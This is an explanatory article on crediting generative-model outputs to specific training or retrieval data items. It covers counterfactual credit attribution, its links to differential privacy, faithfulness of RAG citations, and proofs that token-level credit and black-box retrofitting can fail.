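# Credit attribution for generative models: tracing individual outputs to data items

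## What it means to credit one output to particular data items

Credit attribution for generative models is the practice of naming the data behind a model's outputs. A generative model is a program that produces text, pictures or music after its developers have fitted it to a large collection of existing works. Each document, image or song that could receive credit is a *data item*, and the items that a system names form its *credit set*. *Model-level credit* uses one credit set for the whole model, whatever it produces, while *output-level credit* gives each poem, picture or melody its own credit set, which can differ from one output to the next.

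The demand for output-level credit comes from fairly ordinary obligations. A researcher who borrows a finding has to cite it. Licences such as CC BY 4.0 let anyone copy and adapt a work if they credit its creator (Livni, Moran and colleagues, *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, 2024), which they can't do without knowing who the creator is. Artists want payment, or at least their name, on work that draws on theirs, and people harmed by an output want to find the source of the harm. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) describes the ideal as every output coming with a page that lists each work that contributed more than a negligible amount, along with its licence.

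### How data reaches an output

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data used to train a language model and data the finished model receives while it is generating. Both can shape the model's behaviour.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds. A computer feeds the model a fragment of a work, compares the model's prediction with what the work contains, and adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction is slightly closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the adjustments from all the works end up mixed together in the same parameters. The model does not store a library of the works, although it can still reproduce some items word for word or nearly so (*memorisation*). Tracing an output back to training data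 is hard because nothing in the parameters is labelled with the work it came from.

A trained model can also use a *deployment-time dataset*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks passages from a document store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A developer may also add worked examples to the prompt. Neither changes the model's parameters. An engineer can delete a document from the store and ask the question again in seconds, whereas properly removing a work from the training data requires retraining the model.

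Most language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the text before it. If the three tokens of a short output have probabilities 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, the model produces that output with probability 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a data item that changes an early token can change everything after it.

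Many image and music generators use diffusion instead. In training, a network learns to remove noise added to real examples. To generate an output, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a picture or sound remains.

### One model, three works, two outputs

The simplest way to test whether an item shaped an output is to remove it and see what changes. Livni and colleagues first state this idea for human authors, saying that someone who does not acknowledge an earlier work should be able to produce their own as if they had never known it. For a model, the *removal test* compares what the system produces with an item to what it would produce without it. Their formal version, counterfactual credit attribution, requires that when a system does not credit an item, it behaves nearly as if it had never had that item.

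Suppose a developer trains a model on three works, A, B and C, and the model produces output 1 with probability 0.30 for some prompt. The developer then trains three more models, leaving out one work each time. The probability of output 1 falls to 0.02 without A and 0.29 without B, and stays at 0.30 without C. A change in one token's probability could account for the whole fall to 0.02. If output 1 has three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, lowering the second to 0.05 is enough, since 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02. The original model also produces an output 2, which is affected only by leaving out C.

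All three works helped set the parameters, so the model-level credit set is A, B and C. The output-level set is A alone for output 1 and C alone for output 2. B is in neither, though it might well be in the set for some third output.

A fixed list doesn't show which works affected a particular output. A user who wants to publish output 1 finds three names on the list and can't tell that only A's licence needs checking. C's creator learns that the model used C, which they may already have known, but not that output 2 depends on it. If A's author complains to a court about output 1, the list establishes that the model had A to learn from, but it would establish the same for output 2, on which A had no effect. This is a nuisance with three works, but with millions of documents the list no longer narrows down the possible sources.

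Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, want credit to be specific to each generated output, whereas crediting the training process yields one fixed credit set for the model. They also care about the length of the credit set, because the user can have to check each credited document or pay a licence fee for it. A system that always credits its entire dataset automatically meets the formal condition, but they call such credit worthless. Livni and colleagues similarly note that the training data disclosure required of developers by the EU's AI Act does not reveal whether a given piece of content derives from a given work.

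A fixed list is sometimes enough. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence may satisfy some creators' financial interests without fine-grained credit, and that a provider whose data is free to use with acknowledgement may be content with a public mention. A fixed list is less useful for building a reputation, since a writer becomes known as an expert only when readers can connect particular contributions with the writer's name. Fine-grained credit also requires disclosure, because outsiders cannot match an output to training items that the developer keeps secret.

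### Resemblance, supply and difference

Attributing an output to a data item can mean showing that the output resembles the item, that the item was an input to the system, or that the output would have differed without the item. These claims are easy to confuse. Because "attribution" can refer to any of them, a report that a system "attributes" an output to a source does not specify which claim the system's makers have evidence for.

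Resemblance is the easiest evidence of origin to check, and the weakest. Livni and colleagues quote an illustration from a 1991 US Supreme Court opinion, in which two poets who know nothing of each other compose identical poems, so neither copied the other. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a likeness in rhythm, harmony or playing style cannot confirm that a music generator used a particular track, because other tracks in the training data may share those traits. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source *corroborative* if it supports what the output states. The same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model, so corroboration is not evidence of how either model produced it. Conversely, a training text that did affect an output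 may look unrelated to it.

A log of the documents or recordings a system receives shows what was supplied to it; for training data, the equivalent is a complete inventory of the training set. But an input can be supplied and have little effect on the output. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the music company Neutune, compared their own generator, MixAudio, with an outside one, ACE-Step. Both take a short recording to set the timbre of a new instrumental part and a mix of existing parts to set its harmony. The researchers replaced that mix with one from another track and generated the part again. MixAudio's harmony followed the substitute, and its correlation with that mix rose from 0.00 to 0.21. ACE-Step's correlation with the mix stayed between 0.00 and 0.10 throughout, on a scale where unrelated clips score 0.02 and properly matched ones 0.20. An accurate log of ACE-Step's inputs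 would therefore list a track whose harmony the new part barely reflects. The comparison comes from a competitor, but the point about logs does not depend on which product is better.

The removal test addresses the claim about difference, and using it requires deciding which differences matter. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain source, only the wording would have changed, so the source did not contribute under a test based on meaning. If the answer would have been "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content would have changed, so the source did contribute. A test based only on the model's loss on the original answer could credit the source in either case.

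The citations that a RAG system attaches to its answers can be read in all three ways at once. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that gives Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model may have learned the answer in training and attached the document afterwards, in which case deleting the document would not change the answer. A reader cannot tell whether this happened, because the text is the same either way.

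Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a model can cite a passage merely because it shares words with the answer. An open model with seven billion parameters correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. On three question sets based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9 to 15 per cent of cited sentences; on a set based on web pages, it did so for 3 per cent. The model never cited those passages in control runs without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a figure of up to 57 per cent, with a much larger model and without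 that control. Both experiments altered the passages, so neither figure measures how often citations are wrong in ordinary use. The experiments do show that a citation is poor evidence that the answer would have differed without the source.

### Yes-or-no credit and graded scores

Cohen and Zhang treat credit as binary and attached to individual items, on the model of academic writing and intellectual property law. Much of the technical research on training data computes graded scores instead. In the toy example, the obvious score is the fall in probability when a work is missing, which is 0.28 for A, 0.01 for B and zero for C. Scores can also be negative. The size of a score is usually read as the strength of an item's influence, and its sign as whether the item reinforced the model's behaviour or worked against it (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*). The unit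 being scored can range from a single token to a whole collection of texts, so a score for a song measures something different from a score for an artist's catalogue.

Turning scores into a credit set requires choosing a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, output 1 is credited to A alone, and with 0.005 it is credited to both A and B. The scores don't determine which cutoff to use, so the choice depends on the purpose. A scholar compiling references might want the shorter list, while a publisher worried about lawsuits might want the longer one.

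The plain removal test also divides graded credit badly when items duplicate each other. Suppose the training set contains a second copy of A, and either copy alone is enough to keep the probability of output 1 at 0.30. Removing one copy now changes nothing, so each scores zero, although removing both would lower the probability to 0.02. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids this by adding the items one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes when it is added. Whichever copy is added first contributes 0.28 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.14. The scores then add up to the whole effect, and equally useful items get equal scores. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* recommends the rule partly for these two properties. Calculating the Shapley value directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires the model's behaviour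 with many combinations of the data, and for training data each new combination means another round of training.

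## A formal definition of credit and where in a model's life it can apply

The removal test doesn't specify how large a difference must be to count. A generative model draws its outputs at random, so comparing one run with an item to one run without it proves little. The useful comparison is between how likely each possible result is with the item and how likely it is without it. Livni and colleagues take their measure of when these probabilities are "nearly the same" from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for publishing statistics, and later trained models, without exposing anyone whose records went into them.

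### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital computes a figure from its patients' records, adds random noise and publishes the result. A patient has little to fear if each possible result is about as likely with that patient's record in the data as without it. Call the two probability distributions P (with the record) and Q (without it). They are (ε, δ)-close if, for every set E of possible results,

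P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 per cent. Delta (δ) is a small fixed allowance, which matters mostly for rare results. If a record raises the chance of some result from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio is 1,000 and no small ε permits the change, but a δ of one in a million does. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical.

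An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this closeness holds for every dataset and every single record in it. (Some authors, among them Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, swap the record for another one instead of deleting it.)

In the three-work example from the previous section, output 1 had probability 0.30 with all three works in the training data, 0.29 without B and 0.02 without A. For that output alone, with δ = 0, removing B requires an ε of only 0.034, while removing A requires 2.71 (the natural logarithm of 15), which is far too large for the probabilities to count as "nearly the same".

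### The definition

Counterfactual credit attribution (CCA) applies this measure to systems that name their sources. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset S and returns a pair (c, R), where c is the content or model it produces and R is its credit set, which may contain only items from S. Write S − z for the dataset with item z deleted. M is an (ε, δ)-counterfactual credit attributor if, for every dataset S and every item z in it, at least one of these conditions holds:

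- M always credits z, so that Pr[z ∈ R] = 1.
- The distribution of (c, R) on S, given that z ∉ R, is (ε, δ)-close to the distribution of (c, R) on S − z.

Across runs in which the system does not credit an item, the content it generates and its credit set must have nearly the same joint distribution as if the system had never had the item. This requirement does not apply to an item that the system always credits, because there are no uncredited runs to compare.

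The phrase "given that z ∉ R" allows a system to credit an item in some runs but not others. For example, suppose a system's only data item is a limerick. In half of its runs it writes a limerick and credits the source, and in the rest it writes a haiku and credits nobody. Without the limerick in its data, it always writes the haiku. Its uncredited runs therefore match the counterfactual exactly, and it satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0. If it stopped giving credit, half of its runs would still produce limericks that it could not have written without the source, so it would fail CCA for any δ below 0.5.

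Deleting a record and replacing it are nearly interchangeable tests for privacy, but not for credit. Livni and colleagues delete the item because a replacement might itself be something the system should credit. The output could then change drastically even though the original item had no effect.

The definition is also one-sided, because it tests for missing credit but not for surplus credit. A system that always credits an irrelevant sonnet is exempt from any test on that sonnet, and a system that credits its whole dataset is exempt from every test. If a system never credits anything, conditioning on "z not credited" excludes no runs, so the definition requires its results on S to be close to its results on S − z for every z. This requirement is differential privacy, and it means that a system may credit nobody only if no single item makes much difference to its results.

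Researchers had already studied an intermediate case called semi-private learning, in which the designer picks some public examples in advance and the algorithm must treat all the others privately. The public examples act as a credit set fixed before anyone looks at the data. Under CCA, the algorithm may choose the credit set after examining all the data, and the choice can be very sensitive to individual items.

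### Support vectors

Livni and colleagues illustrate the definition with the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting points into two classes. Given two groups of points in a plane, it finds the line that separates them with the widest gap. The line depends only on the points at the edges of the gap, which are called support vectors.

Suppose a support vector machine is trained on points on a number line, with 1, 2 and 4 labeled "no" and 8, 9 and 12 labeled "yes". It puts the boundary at 6, halfway between its support vectors, 4 and 8. Deleting the example at 2 changes neither the boundary nor the support vectors, but deleting the one at 4 moves the boundary to 5. A machine that credits only its support vectors therefore satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0, however many other examples it was trained on.

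This is an instance of *stable sample compression*. A compression scheme selects a few examples and rebuilds its classification rule from those alone. Under the definition in *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024), the scheme is stable if deleting unselected examples never changes which ones it selects. A stable scheme that credits its selected examples gives a stronger guarantee than CCA, because deleting any group of uncredited examples at once leaves the result unchanged. CCA guarantees this only for one item at a time.

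### Two copies of the same work

A guarantee about single deletions seems to fail when the data contain duplicates. With the two copies of A from the previous section, deleting either one leaves the probability of output 1 at 0.30, and only deleting both lowers it to 0.02. The guarantee therefore seems to allow the system to leave both copies uncredited.

Livni and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their definition implies that a system with both copies violates CCA if it credits neither. If the second copy is deleted, the system's results must stay nearly the same because that copy was uncredited. With only the first copy left, the system must therefore still produce output 1 about as often and still give no credit. But deleting the first copy as well would make output 1 rare, so the definition also requires the system to credit that copy, which is a contradiction.

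The argument works only because the definition compares content together with its credit set. If it compared content alone, a system could credit A when there was one copy and stop crediting it when a second was added, because the probability of output 1 would stay the same.

Whether the contradiction arises depends on ε. When δ = 0, deleting a copy can shrink the probability of the event "the system produces output 1 and credits no copy of A" by at most a factor of e^ε. That probability is 0.30 with both copies present and uncredited, and after two deletions it can't exceed 0.02, the probability of output 1 with no copy at all. So e^(2ε) must be at least 15, and ε must be at least 1.35. For a single unduplicated work, the lower bound on ε was 2.71. With m copies it is 2.71/m, which is only 0.09 for 30 copies, so at ε = 0.1 the argument no longer rules out a system that credits none of the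 30. The definition therefore gives weaker protection to a text that appears all over the web than to one that appears once, unless the system's designers first merge the copies into one data item.

CCA also doesn't specify which copy gets the credit. A system can satisfy it by always crediting the same copy, crediting both, or picking one at random. This is reasonable if both copies come from the same author. But if two publishers each hold a licence to the text, one of them can go uncredited every time, whereas the Shapley value would give both the same score.

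### How many items a learner has to credit

A definition of credit would be of little use if only systems with enormous credit sets could satisfy it. Livni and colleagues examine how small the credit set can be in a standard mathematical model of learning. A learner receives n labelled examples, drawn at random from an unknown source. With probability at least 1 − β, it must return a rule that mislabels at most a fraction α of new examples from the same source. The correct labels come from some rule in a known class, such as the class of threshold rules, each of which answers "yes" to every number at or above a cutoff.

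The difficulty of a class depends on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a cutoff can give a single point either label, but no cutoff labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

Livni and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension d has a learner that satisfies CCA exactly, with ε = δ = 0, and credits only O(d log n) of its n examples, meaning at most a constant times d log n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million only doubles log n. In this model, the best learner with no credit requirement needs roughly d/α examples, and the learner that gives credit needs more by only a logarithmic factor.

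The learner is a version of AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak rules into a strong one. In each round it draws a small random batch of examples, favouring those that earlier rounds got wrong, and fits a simple rule to the batch. The final rule is a vote among these simple rules. Livni and colleagues credit the examples that the algorithm drew. They rely on a result from *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (2024): given that the algorithm never drew a particular example, the selection it made has exactly the same distribution as if that example had not been in the data.

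They leave open whether the number of credited examples can stop growing with n altogether. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI-generated proof that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples, whatever the sample size. This comes close to answering the question, but the theorem does not guarantee that the scheme is stable, so deleting an unselected example may change the selection. The scheme also passes along a short string of bits computed from the whole sample, which gives uncredited examples a second way to affect the result.

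### When the choice of whom to credit must be private

Support vector machines show how unstable a credit set can be. If the example at 4 is removed, the example at 2 is credited instead. Livni and colleagues also study a stricter definition, *sample DP-compression*, that rules out this instability. It requires differential privacy both in choosing which k examples to credit and in how the algorithm uses all the uncredited examples.

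Suppose 10 per cent of the items in a collection are useful and the rest are junk. Someone wants to select as many useful items as possible and must do so privately. A technique called randomised response marks each useful item with probability p = 0.75 and each junk item with probability 0.25, and the person then selects only from the marked items. Out of 1,000 items, about 75 of the 100 useful ones and 225 of the 900 junk ones are marked. This raises the useful share from 10 per cent in the whole collection to 75/300, or 25 per cent, among the marked items.

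The privacy loss is ε = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, because changing an item from junk to useful triples its chance of a mark. Livni and colleagues prove that no private selection can do essentially better, because it can multiply the expected share of any kind of item by at most e^ε, apart from a term that is negligible for the usual small values of δ. Here this bound allows 30 per cent, and a sharper form gives exactly the 25 per cent that randomised response reaches in a large collection.

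This severely limits credit attribution. If one document in a million matters to an output, a private selection with ε = 1.10 would raise the expected share of such documents to three in a million. Naming the right source requires a selection that depends heavily on individual items, which is possible with ordinary CCA but not with the private version.

The limit also affects learning. Livni and colleagues prove that for every class, either a differentially private algorithm can learn it with no credited examples, or any scheme with private selection must credit on the order of 1/α examples. Crediting that many is little better than ignoring privacy and learning from O(d/α) credited examples alone, up to logarithmic factors. Thresholds on an infinite number line, which *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) uses as the standard example, fall in the second group because no private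 algorithm can learn them. With ordinary CCA, the support vector machine learns these thresholds and never credits more than two examples. With private selection, cutting the permitted error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the minimum number of credited examples roughly tenfold.

The proof turns a scheme with few credits into a private learner. It starts with such a scheme for thresholds and dilutes the real examples with so many copies of a dummy example that the credited ones are probably all dummies. By the limit on private selection, the scheme can't selectively credit the real ones, so it uses them only in ways the privacy constraint allows. Diluting the data multiplies the error on real examples by a factor proportional to k, so if k were much smaller than 1/α, the result would be a reasonably accurate private learner for thresholds, which is impossible.

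These theorems all concern rules that output yes or no. They show that learned rules can in principle have short, exact credit sets, but they do not show how to train a language model or an image generator with a short credit set.

### Credit at training time

Cohen and Zhang describe three procedures that M can stand for when the definition is applied to a generative model. They differ in which stage of the model's life the definition covers.

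In the most direct reading of Livni and colleagues' definition, M is the training algorithm, the content c is the finished set of parameters, and the credit set lists the training items credited for those parameters. This reading gives model-level credit with a guarantee.

The guarantee extends to everything the model later generates. Naor and colleagues state the relevant property, called post-processing, for differential privacy, but it holds for any two close distributions. If P and Q are close, applying the same procedure to a result drawn from each gives outcomes whose distributions are also close. This is because any event in the final outcome corresponds to the set of starting results that lead to it, and closeness already covers every such set. If the procedure is random, the argument works for each fixed sequence of random choices, and averaging over those sequences preserves the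 inequalities. Here the procedure is generating text from a prompt. So if training did not credit an item, the model's answers to any prompt or series of prompts are distributed nearly as they would have been if the developer had trained without that item. This assumes that the training data is not consulted again during generation.

A training-time credit set is therefore valid for every output, but only as a statement about the items missing from it. Suppose the credit set of the three-work model is A and C. A user who receives output 1 learns that B made little difference. C is also on the list, although deleting it leaves the probability of output 1 at 0.30. Removing C from the list for output 1 would be correct, but the training-time guarantee doesn't justify the removal because it doesn't cover how C affected any particular output. Cohen and Zhang reject defining credit at training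 time for that reason.

### Credit at deployment time

Cohen and Zhang instead hold the trained model fixed and apply CCA to a deployment-time dataset, such as a searchable document store. The procedure takes a dataset S and a prompt x and returns an output with its own credit set. It must satisfy CCA separately for every prompt.

This produces output-level credit, and the comparison is easy to interpret because only the document store changes. In the Berlin example, the system need not credit the retrieved document if it would have given the same answer without it. If a company's internal memo supplied a sales figure that the model could not otherwise have known, the system has to credit the memo.

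The drawback is that the calculation excludes training data. If the model learned about Berlin from an encyclopaedia during training, the encyclopaedia can't appear in the credit set, because it isn't in S. A compliant system could return an empty credit set for a poem that depends heavily on one poet's work if that work was in the training data but not in the document store.

### Credit from training data to single outputs

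Most disputes over credit for generative models involve cases like that poet's. To cover them, the definition would have to apply *end-to-end*, to the whole process of training a model and then answering prompts, and each answer would need its own credit set of training items.

Crediting each answer separately is difficult because the same parameters produce every answer. Suppose the system credits data item A for one answer but not for the next. The second answer must then have nearly the same probability distribution as if A had never been in the training data, even though training on A changed the parameters that produce it. If the user pastes the first answer into the second prompt, A can also influence the second answer through that prompt.

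No one has worked out such a system for credit, but privacy researchers have long studied a similar one. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, proposed keeping the trained model hidden and applying the privacy guarantee only to its answers. Their baseline method splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and publishes a noisy majority vote, so any one training example can affect only one vote. For a single question, the number of examples this method needs is proportional to the VC dimension, as in learning without privacy.

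Repeated questions are harder because each answer reveals more about the data. Yan notes that with the standard way of adding up these losses, the data needed grows with the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions take about 100 times as much data as one. Yan reduces this growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of questions if the questions don't depend on earlier answers. When they do, as they often do in a conversation with a chatbot, Yan has a comparable result only for halfspaces (rules that separate points with a line or plane) and leaves other classes open.

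The obstacle to private learning returns when a system must answer an unlimited number of questions. Naor and colleagues prove that any system that answers questions privately forever, using only its original training set, could be turned into a private learner with the same amount of data. No such learner exists for thresholds on an infinite number line. Their solution is to learn from the questions too, which assumes that the questions resemble the training data and means the system must also protect the people who ask them.

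Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, studied systems that choose an action for each user in turn, based on information about that user, and learn from the results. Under ordinary differential privacy, such a system's losses keep growing in proportion to the number of users, because a good choice for a user inevitably reveals something about that user. They therefore switched to *joint* differential privacy, which lets the action shown to a user depend freely on that user's information and protects that information only in what everyone else receives. An end-to-end version of CCA would need a similar exemption, so that an item could freely influence only the outputs that credit it.

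An algorithm can also make far fewer mistakes when it protects only its answers rather than the whole model. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) compares an algorithm that publishes its current rule in every round with one that publishes only its latest prediction. Over T rounds, in one range of privacy settings, the number of mistakes must grow at least as fast as (log T)^(2/3) for the algorithm that publishes rules. The algorithm that publishes predictions can keep its mistakes to the order of (log log T)², although the constant factor can be enormous.

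Cohen and Zhang leave end-to-end credit for future work and expect it to be harder than its privacy counterparts. That expectation is unproven, and the thresholds example suggests the opposite, since CCA permits a learner there that privacy forbids. Their better argument is that CCA has no general rule for combining computations on the same data. Under differential privacy, the combined result of two private computations is still private, and its ε and δ are the sums of the two computations' values. Every privacy method for answering many questions depends on some rule of this kind. CCA, however, can fail even within a single answer when a model gives credit token by token.

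## Proofs about models that write one token at a time

Cohen and Zhang prove that a language model can credit documents perfectly for every token and still fail to satisfy counterfactual credit attribution (CCA) for the whole output. Their result concerns the natural way to build a CCA model, in which the model lists the documents behind each token it picks and the system credits every listed document at the end. Designers of differentially private language models often work token by token because the privacy guarantees for individual tokens combine into a guarantee for the whole output. Cohen and Zhang also prove that adding credit to an existing model from outside can take an impractical amount of computation. Both results concern credit at deployment time, for the documents in a searchable store.

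### Perfect credit for every token

The counterexample has a store with a single document and a model that writes two tokens, each "a" or "b". The first token is "a" with probability p, here 0.1, and "b" otherwise. The document doesn't affect this choice and gets no credit for it. After "b", the model always writes "a", with or without the document, but it credits the document whenever the store contains it. The document changes what the model writes only after "a". Without the document, the model always writes "b" next. With it, the model is equally likely to write "b", crediting nothing, or "a", crediting the document.

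Each step satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0. The first token has the same distribution with or without the document. After "a", whenever the model doesn't credit the document, it writes "b", as it always would without the document. After "b", the model always credits the document, so CCA imposes no condition there. The average counts of each complete text in 1,000 runs are as follows.

| Text | Runs with the document | Runs without it |
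|---|---|---|
| ab | 50, no credit | 100 |
| aa | 50, with credit | 0 |
| ba | 900, with credit | 900 |

Only 50 of the runs with the document carry no credit, and all 50 produce "ab". CCA requires the probability of "ab" among these uncredited runs, which is 1, to be close to its probability without the document, which is 0.1. With δ = 0, ε for the whole text must therefore be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If p were one in a million, ε would have to be at least about 13.8. For any ε, and any δ below 1, a small enough p violates the condition.

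Cohen and Zhang need only "ab" for their theorem, but "ba" is a worse failure. It never occurs among the uncredited runs, although it makes up 90 per cent of the runs without the document. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so no ε is large enough unless δ is at least 0.9.

The cause is the condition "given that the system did not credit the document", which for a whole text means that the system did not credit it at any token. This excludes every run that began with "b", because in those runs the system always credits the document at the second token. Conditioning on what happens at the second token therefore raises the probability that the first token is "a" from 10 to 100 per cent. A guarantee for a single token doesn't cover this effect, because it takes the text so far as given. Differential privacy discards no runs, so the ratios for successive tokens multiply.

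A system can fail this way even if it credits every source it uses. Suppose a travel assistant names a city and then looks for a guide to it. In one run in ten, it names Lisbon, then fetches the store's Lisbon guide, uses it and credits it. Runs that don't credit the guide never mention Lisbon, but if the operator deletes the guide, the assistant still names Lisbon in one run in ten. The assistant therefore violates CCA for every δ below 0.1.

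### How large the distortion can get

When the credit for each token is exact, the algebra in Cohen and Zhang's proof gives the size of the distortion. A text's no-credit chance is the product of the probabilities that the model leaves the document uncredited at each successive token. The text's frequency among uncredited runs equals its frequency in the counterfactual, multiplied by its no-credit chance and divided by the average no-credit chance of the texts that the model would write without the document. The no-credit chance is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "ab" and zero for "ba". The average is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so "ab" is ten times too common among uncredited runs.

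The model gives unnecessary credit after "b", where the document changes nothing, but the problem remains without that credit, though it is less severe. In that case 950 runs are uncredited and 50 of them read "ab". That is 5.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the counterfactual, so ε must still be at least 0.64. The problem is worse for longer texts. If the choice that follows "a" comes up ten times in a row instead of once, the ratio grows to about 920 and ε must be at least 6.8.

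Cohen and Zhang also prove a lower bound for models whose credit for each token is only approximately right. Write ε for the value that each token satisfies, ε′ for the value that the whole text satisfies, and L for the number of tokens. For a document that the system doesn't always credit, and for every text that can appear without crediting it,

ε′ ≥ ln(the text's no-credit chance / the probability that a run never credits the document) − L · ε.

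In the example, the probability that a run never credits the document is p/2, or 0.05. The bound for "ab" is then ln(0.5/0.05) − 0 = ln 10, as before.

The bound rises as ε falls, which seems to imply that better credit for each token makes credit for the whole text worse. Cohen and Zhang call this counterintuitive and warn that a model with a different ε would usually have different values in the rest of the formula too. The subtracted term allows for the possibility that small errors at each token might cancel the distortion. It grows with each token, reaching 10 for a text of 1,000 tokens with ε = 0.01, so the bound is then useful only if the ratio inside the logarithm exceeds 22,000. The theorem therefore rules out a general rule for adding up credit, but it doesn't establish that any particular chatbot's credit fails.

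### Adding credit from outside

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and build a wrapper that passes prompts to it, returns its text and attaches a credit set. Cohen and Zhang call this *retrofitting*. The wrapper has only black-box access to the model. It can give the model any prompt, with or without the document in the store, and either draw a next token or get the probability of a particular one. It must return every text with exactly the same probability as the model, or it could ignore the store and have nothing to credit. It must also credit the document about as rarely as CCA allows, because a wrapper that credited everything would otherwise qualify.

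*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) discusses *near access-freeness*, a copyright condition related to differential privacy. A model meets the condition if it is at most 2^k times as likely to produce any output as a "safe" model that never had access to a given work. A developer can get such a model from any training algorithm, without looking inside the algorithm, by combining two models trained on separate parts of the data. If no event differs in probability by more than 0.5 between those two models, k is at most 1. However, the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, a weakness much like that of token-by-token credit. Cohen proves that a user with a fixed series of prompts can extract training data verbatim from a model that satisfies the condition, at k bits per answer.

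For CCA, the wrapper has to work out how often it may leave the document uncredited. Let R be that probability for some prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes a text y with the document, and q(y) the probability without it. Uncredited runs that produce y can't be more common than all runs that produce y, so y makes up at most p(y)/R of the uncredited runs. With δ = 0, CCA requires that share to be at least e^−ε · q(y). Hence, for every text y,

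R ≤ e^ε · p(y)/q(y).

In the two-token example with ε = 0, "ab" has probability 0.05 with the document and 0.1 without it, so R is at most one half. A wrapper can reach one half by never giving credit on "ab", always giving it on "aa" and giving it at random on half of the "ba" outputs. On average, 500 of 1,000 runs with the document are then uncredited, of which 50 read "ab" and 450 read "ba", the same proportions as without the document. Token-by-token credit named the document in 95 per cent of runs and still violated CCA. Naming it in 50 per cent is enough if the wrapper credits the right outputs, but this requires information about the one text whose probability the document reduces most.

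### The hidden string

In Cohen and Zhang's second proof, that text is practically impossible to find. They define one model for every possible string z of a given length, say 20 bits. Starting from an empty prompt, the model writes 21 bits. Each is a fair coin toss with or without the document, except when the document is in the store and the first 20 bits are exactly z. Then the probability that the last bit is 0 falls from 1/2 to e^−ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With ε = 0 and γ = 1/2, this probability is 1/4.

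Let y be z followed by 0. The first 20 coin tosses have the same probability under p and q, so they cancel and p(y)/q(y) = e^−ε(1 − γ). The inequality for R then gives R ≤ 1 − γ, so the system must credit the document with probability at least γ. Cohen and Zhang show, by solving a linear program, that crediting it with probability γ is also enough.

This result is strange because the document almost never affects the text. When the model starts from an empty prompt with γ = 1/2 and ε = 0, the document changes no event's probability by more than 2^−20 × 0.25, or about one in four million. Yet the system must credit the document in half of all runs. The credit also goes to the wrong texts. Exact CCA here requires crediting the document in half of the runs unrelated to z, two thirds of those that produce z followed by 1, and none of those that produce z followed by 0.

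The effect is tiny only for someone who doesn't know the string z. If a user enters z as the prompt, the probability of the next bit shifts by 25 percentage points, however long z is.

The proof that retrofitting is hard uses the wrapper's credits to find the string z. A wrapper that gives as little credit as possible credits the document with probability γ if the prompt matches the start of z, and never if the prompt differs from z anywhere. With γ = 1/2, someone can therefore find z one bit at a time. They enter 0 as the prompt and run the wrapper six times. If it credits the document even once, the first bit is 0, and if it never does, the first bit is almost certainly 1. They then add a 0 after the bits found so far and repeat. Finding a 20-bit string this way takes 120 runs and succeeds with probability above two-thirds.

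Without the wrapper's credit, every query to the model returns a fair coin toss, whatever z is, unless the query contains z. Finding z with probability two thirds therefore takes at least 2^20/3 queries, about 350,000. The wrapper gets information about z only from the same model, so the 120 runs must make at least that many queries in total, and at least one run must make about 2,900. For a 40-bit string, the same calculation gives 280 runs and about 1.3 billion queries in one of them, although the text is only 41 bits long.

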